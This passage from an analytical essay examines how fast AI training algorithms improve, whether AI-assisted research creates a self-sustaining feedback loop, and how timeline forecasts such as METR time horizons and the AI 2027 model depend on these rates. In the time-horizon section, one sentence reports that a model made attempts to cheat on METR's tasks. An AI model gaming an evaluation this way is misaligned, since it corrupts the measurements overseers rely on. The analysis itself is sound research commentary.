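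This rate depends heavily on the choice of 2019 as the starting year. The contest began in 2024, but its starting recipe resembled GPT-2's, so Gundlach treats the whole gain as progress since GPT-2. The rate would be several times higher if measured from 2024, though contestants could borrow methods that others had invented since GPT-2. They also tuned their entries to this test, and the contest's founder has said some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the compute behind each entry, which adds some uncertainty. Allowing for better data and better use of it raises his estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

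Gundlach notes that 1.6-fold a year is remarkably close to the 1.58-fold that an earlier version of his team's paper implied for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match is partly luck, because the paper's figure includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while the speedrun starts from a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the paper implies a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun 6.77-fold.

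The paper's figure also depends on the choice of years. The paper spreads a 155-fold saving over 2012 to 2023, which gives a halving time of about 18 months. Forethought spreads the same saving over 2017 to 2025 and gets about 13 months, compared with 7 months when compute is allowed to grow. Nearly all of the saving comes from the switch to Transformers, and progress at that size has been much slower since then.

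In the small-scale experiments, progress from methods alone was about 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, or 1.6- to 2.2-fold with data included. These figures are the closest available to a measurement of progress without growth in compute. They may still overstate how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, because many of the methods came from developers whose budgets were rising.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

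Gundlach's team shows how much a measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on growing compute. If developers trained mixture-of-experts Transformers of an unchanged design, with compute growing at the historical rate, the models' algorithmic efficiency would rise by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It wouldn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold advantage over them.

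The 63 percent comes entirely from compute growing about 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew 2-fold a year instead, the same relationship would give about 27 percent, and if compute stopped growing, the figure would be zero.

This is a problem for forecasts that multiply 5-fold growth in compute by 3-fold algorithmic progress. If part of the algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute, slower growth in compute reduces both numbers. Forecasters also risk counting a gain twice. The benefit that today's models get from extra compute already includes the Transformer's better scaling, so adding a historical rate of algorithmic progress measured against older designs counts part of the Transformer's advantage again.

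Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this dependence. In the usual model, ability is A × C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In their alternative it is

ability = min(A, C) × C

where min(A, C) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose C is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until the developer gets more compute. If C then doubles to 200 and A is already at least that high, ability quadruples to 40,000. Reality is presumably somewhere between the two models. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's experiments as conclusive evidence against the simple one, which seems too strong given how far those experiments had to be extrapolated.

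Less compute could also make new methods harder to find. The advantage of a scale-dependent method may be too small to notice in a small experiment, especially against an older method that researchers have spent years tuning. Ho similarly argues that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. With a lot of compute, the advantage is hard to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM about 100-fold at today's scale.

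One proposed international agreement to slow AI down would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year. If algorithmic progress depends on scale, the cap alone would stay effective for longer than that figure suggests, so there would be less need to restrict research. It would also be harder to hold back algorithms while letting compute grow, because larger runs would keep making good methods easier to find.

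Ho thinks progress that comes from data could depend less on growing compute. But Patel and Han's newer datasets are mostly better selections from the same fixed stock of web pages, and the gains from better selection will eventually run out.

### The case for large discoveries

The same history also gives a reason to expect occasional jumps. Gundlach's team found that progress came mostly from rare design changes, separated by long stretches of small refinements. The team extrapolates that the Transformer gave a 77-fold saving in compute at the levels used in 2017, the year it appeared. Other researchers have estimated a saving of between 20-fold and 60-fold. Developers could have had that saving without any further growth in compute. Another invention of that size would make up for years of slow progress, but nobody knows when one might come.

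Reasoning training, a more recent example, produced a gain of roughly 10-fold for little extra training compute. It may still have depended on earlier growth in compute, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts, needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Forethought reports that small models level off much sooner. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with scale.

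DeepSeek-V3 is also ambiguous evidence. Export controls limited the access that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had to the best chips. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as evidence that algorithms can advance on limited hardware, but adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

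Ho doubts that researchers could easily find methods that greatly improve performance at fixed compute, since they would probably have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they might not have, because while compute was growing quickly, developers had much more reason to look for methods that suited large runs than small ones. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that work with limited compute, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. There is no direct evidence on how much they would find, because compute grew throughout the period that these studies cover. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should assume slower algorithmic progress than usual, but leave some probability for a sudden large gain.

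## Does AI that helps with AI research speed up algorithmic progress?

People have done most of the research behind better training methods, but AI systems now do a growing share. If better systems find better methods, those methods will produce even better systems. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, two researchers point out that people use the term for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous growth.

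People often conflate three claims about AI speeding up AI research. The weakest is that AI helps developers write more code. A stronger claim is that this help makes algorithms improve faster. The strongest is that progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips.

### A small model of the loop

Most analyses adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Let E be software efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given ability halves. Its growth rate is

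g = c × R^a × E^(−b)

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If a is 0.5, quadrupling effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as developers hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all of it, doubling E lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to E and g varies as E^(a−b). Growth then accelerates if r = a/b is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

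Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling makes growth about 1.41 times faster. The next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, so efficiency reaches 16 times its starting level after 31 months. The formula makes efficiency infinite after 41 months, so it must stop holding before then. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, r is 0.5. The next three doublings then take 17, 24 and 34 months, so the same 16-fold gain takes more than seven years.

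A feedback loop that fades can still begin with a sudden speedup. If automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight in the second case, efficiency would start growing 3.2 times as fast, then slow to its old growth rate by the time it had risen tenfold. That tenfold gain would take about 60 percent as long as it would have at the old rate. Evidence that AI has sped up research therefore doesn't show that r is above 1.

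### Estimating r

If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was very large.

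Their other estimate uses OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute gets two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about that share of the research budget. With these weights, research effort grew by 1.15 a year on a natural-log scale. Efficiency grew 3-fold a year, or 1.1 on the same scale. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

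That calculation lets compute for experiments grow along with the number of researchers. In a loop driven by software alone, only the number of AI researchers grows. Under the simplest formula for combining the two inputs, r then falls to about a third of its value. It also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The same arithmetic with other rates gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r with experiment compute fixed |
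|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |

With experiment compute fixed, efficiency would need to have improved more than 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1. Even Ho's guess of 10-fold is well below that, and the scale dependence he discussed in his essay for Epoch AI would make the true r lower still. He concluded that a self-sustaining loop was less likely than he had thought, but still gave a roughly 15 percent chance that automated research would produce something like a 100,000-fold gain in a single year.

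Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in any of these values of r. Counts of language-model papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which drew on work in computer vision. OpenAI's staff and budget leave out the academic research it builds on, and including academia would probably raise r, because inputs there have grown more slowly. For efficiency, researchers have only an average growth rate, not a year-by-year record. The model is also being used far outside the conditions Jones built it for, which were economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year. It counts researchers but does not account for differences in their ability, even though infinite copies of GPT-2 would not achieve much.

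They therefore want experiments. One would vary data and algorithms separately to measure how much of the progress comes from each, as Patel and Han have since done with small models. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they invent. A third would test how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. But testing a method at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper substitutes, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

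### What might hold automated researchers back

AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the number of chips, many of them will be waiting for results.

How much AI can speed up algorithmic progress depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which thought can only partly replace them. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, which is still enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days. Nobody has a good estimate of the right setting. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from AI companies' past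 spending, but Ho and Whitfill report that the result reversed when the assumptions changed. Compute and researchers first looked like substitutes, but when the analysis assumed that experiments must grow with the size of frontier models, each looked nearly useless without the other.

More chips would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one, because a second copy of an idea adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and recombine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would still need several rounds of designing and testing.

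Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the Jones model. This is anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the original result holds and r determines the outcome. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology being researched, growth still explodes, but later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

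AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every result. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing at what size the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

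AI may also run out of the kind of improvements it is good at. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

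### More code and more automated research

The evidence that AI produces more code is strong. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes about 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before an early version of its coding agent appeared. The amount of code each engineer adds to the company's software has risen about eightfold since 2024. However, lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a long program may be no more useful than a short one.

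In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI tried to allow for this by looking at the difficulty of the work. It reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed code requiring very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. This suggests that AI helps with demanding work too, but it doesn't show whether the code improved any training method.

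Measures of research itself are newer and depend more on judgement. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that, according to ratings Anthropic made with its own models, the company's systems carried out 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of next steps in research projects with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

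Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher but much less reliable. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded this as very weak evidence, because people gave quick answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

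### Are algorithms improving faster?

In one direct test, METR gave six AI models, working alone as agents, up to $10,000 each to improve on a NanoGPT record from March 2026. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contestants had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The test was hard because the record was already heavily tuned, and it didn't measure what people and AI can achieve together.

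Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's overall work rose quickly during 2026. In September it reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. It estimated the overall speedup at 1.5-fold or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, and at 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

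The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, along with data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which follows the method of the Rosetta Stone paper. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

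METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is less than a doubling. The new finding therefore conflicts less with Anthropic's September statement than the headlines suggest, though METR also had data from newer models.

The result is still uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the judgement about causes.

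The size of the implied jump in software progress is another reason for caution. Tadepalli calculated that software supplied about half of the earlier growth in ability at the frontier. If the same was true here and compute kept growing at its old rate, a 1.9-fold overall pace would mean that software's contribution had nearly tripled. Because these gains multiply, software progress would have risen from 6-fold a year to more than 100-fold. A jump that large makes it likely that some of the gain is specific to tasks with easily checked answers, which are most of what the index measures.

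I would not dismiss the acceleration on these grounds.

 

The evidence favours some real speedup at Anthropic, because METR had access to the company's compute figures and could rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

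### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with staff and compute held fixed. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop passes if the product is above 1:

- The return to research is r, which they set at 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both grow 3-fold a year.
- The response of ability to efficiency is about 6.5, meaning that ability rises by 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
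- The response of research to ability is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra ECI point, and nobody has measured it well.

With the other two quantities at 1 and 6.5, the last has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

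As a rough comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported a 4-fold gain from using Claude. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop falls short. The researchers think the 4-fold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so a two-year average may understate its current value.

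The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r is 1.6 and the threshold drops to about 9 percent, roughly equal to the estimate. At 10-fold, the threshold is 7 percent, and the loop would sustain itself. But the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's survey would come to only 2 to 4 percent per point, below even the lowest of these thresholds. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself.

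Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his arguments that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability brings a smaller speedup than the last, and that further progress needs exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September 2026. METR's report two months later weakened that last argument, at least for Anthropic, but his other arguments don't depend on it.

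Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it requires more research spending than the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both of the worked cases above, so the answer depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that it will, because AI went from unreliable arithmetic to advanced mathematics within a few years and he thinks AI research rewards the same persistence. The comparison is weaker where results are hard to check. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but a new training method may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works.

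METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

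## How are forecasts built, and how far does algorithmic progress move the date?

Forecasters have four main ways to predict when advanced AI will arrive. One is to estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs and when developers will have it. The others are to extend a trend in measured ability, simulate how AI will speed up its own development, or ask many people and pool their answers. Most detailed forecasts combine several of these methods. The effect of algorithmic progress is easiest to see in the compute method, where its rate is a single number that anyone can change.

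### Counting up to a compute requirement

Suppose a milestone needs R times the effective compute of today's best model. If training compute grows c-fold a year and algorithms improve a-fold a year, the wait in years is

T = ln R / (ln c + ln a)

With R at 10,000, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly algorithmic progress | Wait |
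|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | none | 5.7 years |
| 5-fold | 1.6-fold | 4.4 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 5.1 years |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 8.4 years |

Algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year brings the date forward by 2.3 years. Raising the rate to 6-fold saves only another eight months, and raising it to 10-fold saves four months more. So while compute grows quickly and the requirement is this close, it makes little difference which of the published frontier rates is right. It matters more if the milestone is further away, because every wait is proportional to ln R. With R at 100 million, all the figures in the table double.

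A slowdown in compute growth changes the date more. If compute growth falls to 2-fold and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the wait rises from 3.4 to 5.1 years. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold, because some of its gains depend on growing compute, the wait rises to 8.4 years. In this example, that dependence adds over three years, roughly twice the difference in the wait between 1.6-fold and 6-fold algorithmic progress when compute is growing fast.

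The weakest input is the effective compute required, R, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Each extra factor of ten in R adds about ten months to the forecast if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about two years if it grows 3-fold.

Early forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. According to *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train a brain rather than run one, and converted expected algorithmic progress into effective compute. The report's median forecast was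 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop, in which each newly automated research task adds to research effort. The model splits AI software and hardware research into many tasks, and its user guesses how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20 percent. With Davidson's original settings, AGI arrived in 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than expected, and with the newer figures the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. This faster progress moved the date about a decade earlier, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute.

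Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this method's record surprisingly good. That is generous, since Moravec's first predicted date passed long ago and Kurzweil's and Legg's have not yet arrived.

### Extending a trend in measured ability

Instead of estimating a requirement from the brain, a forecaster can measure what AI does now and extend the trend. METR's time horizons are the usual choice. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each takes a skilled person, in most cases by paying people to try it, and has each AI model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve to the results:

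p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a tenth of the 50 percent horizon if β is 0.6.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

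The speed of the trend depends heavily on where it starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the best models' 50 percent horizon:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at almost exactly 12 hours. Reaching a year of human work, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. That would happen in early 2030 at the pace of doubling since 2019, or in late 2027 at the pace since 2024.

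The choice of threshold matters about as much. Two forecasters worked on the same 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, but one put the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at one and a half months and the other at ten years. The gap is 6.3 doublings, which would take 3.4 years at the slower pace and 1.5 years at the faster one. No measurement can settle which threshold is right, because nobody has yet seen what horizon an AI has when it can replace a company's programmers.

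Errors in measuring any one model matter much less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Giving the model perfect marks on every task under 15 minutes also lowers the figure, from 12 hours to 9, because of the shape of the curve, although better scores should not imply lower ability. In March METR also corrected a fitting mistake, cutting recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours after the correction, compared with 5.3 in METR's January table. Even the largest of these changes is less than one doubling and would move a forecast by two to five months.

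The more serious problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was already at 16 hours or more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The human times for long tasks are also shaky, because METR had people complete only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the acceleration since 2024 could be partly an artefact. *How to game the METR plot* had earlier criticised much of the 2025 trend for depending on just 14 tasks of one to four hours.

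Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At the long-run pace, that puts such work about three years behind programming. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a date for AI that can do most jobs needs an extra assumption about work that lacks them.

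The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests than METR's tasks. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The August 2026 forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses 15 points a year as the current rate.

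The earlier figure of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency implies about 15 points for every tenfold rise in effective compute. The 10,000-fold rise in the worked example would therefore add 60 points, which would take four years at the current rate, close to the 3.4 years in the table. But an ECI score has no meaning outside the index, so someone still has to decide whether 60 more points would be enough to automate programming, research, or most jobs.

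### Why a trend cannot isolate algorithms

Both trends reflect everything developers did to improve their models. They bought more chips, found better methods, collected better data and spent more on all of it. A forecaster who extends either trend has therefore already included algorithmic progress.

But the trend doesn't show how much more slowly horizons would have grown without better algorithms, because different rates of algorithmic progress can produce the same line on METR's chart. Suppose a given percentage gain in effective compute always lengthens horizons by the same percentage, and physical compute grows 5-fold a year. With the 196-day doubling time, if algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year, horizons would have doubled every 8 months without those improvements. At 3-fold it would have been 11 months, and at 6-fold 14.

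Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks a likely cause of the acceleration since 2024 is that companies began putting far more compute into reinforcement learning. They can't keep raising its share once it makes up most of training. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The ECI has shown no slowdown so far, and GPT-6 Astra's score implies a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. METR's time horizons are little help in checking for a slowdown, because the measurements became unreliable just when one might have appeared.

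### Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

A simple trend also leaves out the possibility that AI will change the speed of its own development. The AI Futures Project's best-known attempt to include this is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027. Its supporting model estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply.

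The simpler of the two versions started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to a "superexponential" path, on which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. They then added a speedup from AI's help with research.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal showed that the superexponential path makes the horizon infinite on a fixed date, whatever its starting value, even one nanosecond. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65), so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The threshold also matters little on this path. Raising it from one and a half months to ten years delays the date by about eight months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time stays fixed at 4.5 months.

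The forecasters treated the 10 percent as certain and gave little reason for choosing it. titotal drew another accelerating curve that fitted METR's data just as well but reached a horizon of only a few months by 2030, when the superexponential curve had already gone to infinity. Six curves, each with a different rationale, gave dates from less than a year away to never. The code's formula for AI's help with research also implied a much larger speedup since 2022 than the 3 to 30 percent that one of the forecasters had estimated separately.

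Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model, and that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they defended the idea that doublings should eventually get easier, because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably takes less new skill than going from one day to ten. They also argued that a forecast has to include important effects even when there is little data on them, and that theirs was still the least bad model available.

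Outside reactions differed on how much the poor fit mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal in several places demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* responded favorably to the critique, and its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when using the *AI 2027* code. The six curves matter more than the complaint about fit, because the choice of curve largely determines the date and, with so few data points, even a perfect fit would not show which curve to extend.

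### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025. The new one begins with the automated coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version works in these steps:

1. Extend METR's trend, with horizon rising with effective compute instead of with the calendar, and guess the horizon an automated coder would need. This gives the effective compute required.
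2. Project the leading company's compute and staff, allowing for limits on chips, money and energy.
3. Calculate how fast software improves, given the number of researchers, the compute for experiments, AI's help with coding and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.
4. After coding is automated, follow the growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher and then passes all of them.
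5. Repeat with many combinations of settings to get a range of dates.

This model therefore mostly calculates algorithmic progress rather than assuming it. Progress speeds up when AI contributes to it and slows down when compute for experiments runs short. In most of the simulations, software contributes more to progress towards AGI than training compute does.

With median settings, the rebuilt model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the *AI 2027* model's January 2027. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so doubling research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of efficiency, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation. titotal had criticized this part of the model. Slower growth in compute and staff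 added about a year, counting the compute needed for experiments added another, and new estimates of the horizon trend and other settings added the rest.

The strength of the feedback can move the date by years, and the shape of the horizon trend can move it even further. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months with the exponential trend brought it forward to 2030. METR reports that the setting for how quickly doublings get easier or harder can move the automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. There is hardly any data on that setting. Research taste matters mainly after coding is automated. In the model's central case, if taste alone improves at that stage, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20 percent longer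 than the last.

### Anchoring the model to coding speed

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had accepted much of the case against forecasting with time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1.

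Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which matters:

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
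| Today's uplift is only 1.04 | 44 months |

The threshold caused much trouble with horizons but hardly matters here. The forecast depends instead on today's uplift and how quickly it is rising, both of which are hard to measure. The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the mix of people surveyed changed. METR considers its own randomised trials unreliable for newer models, because some developers refused to work without AI on the tasks where they expected it to help most (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

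The August update also added revenue as an anchor. The leading company's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. Revenue is well measured, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

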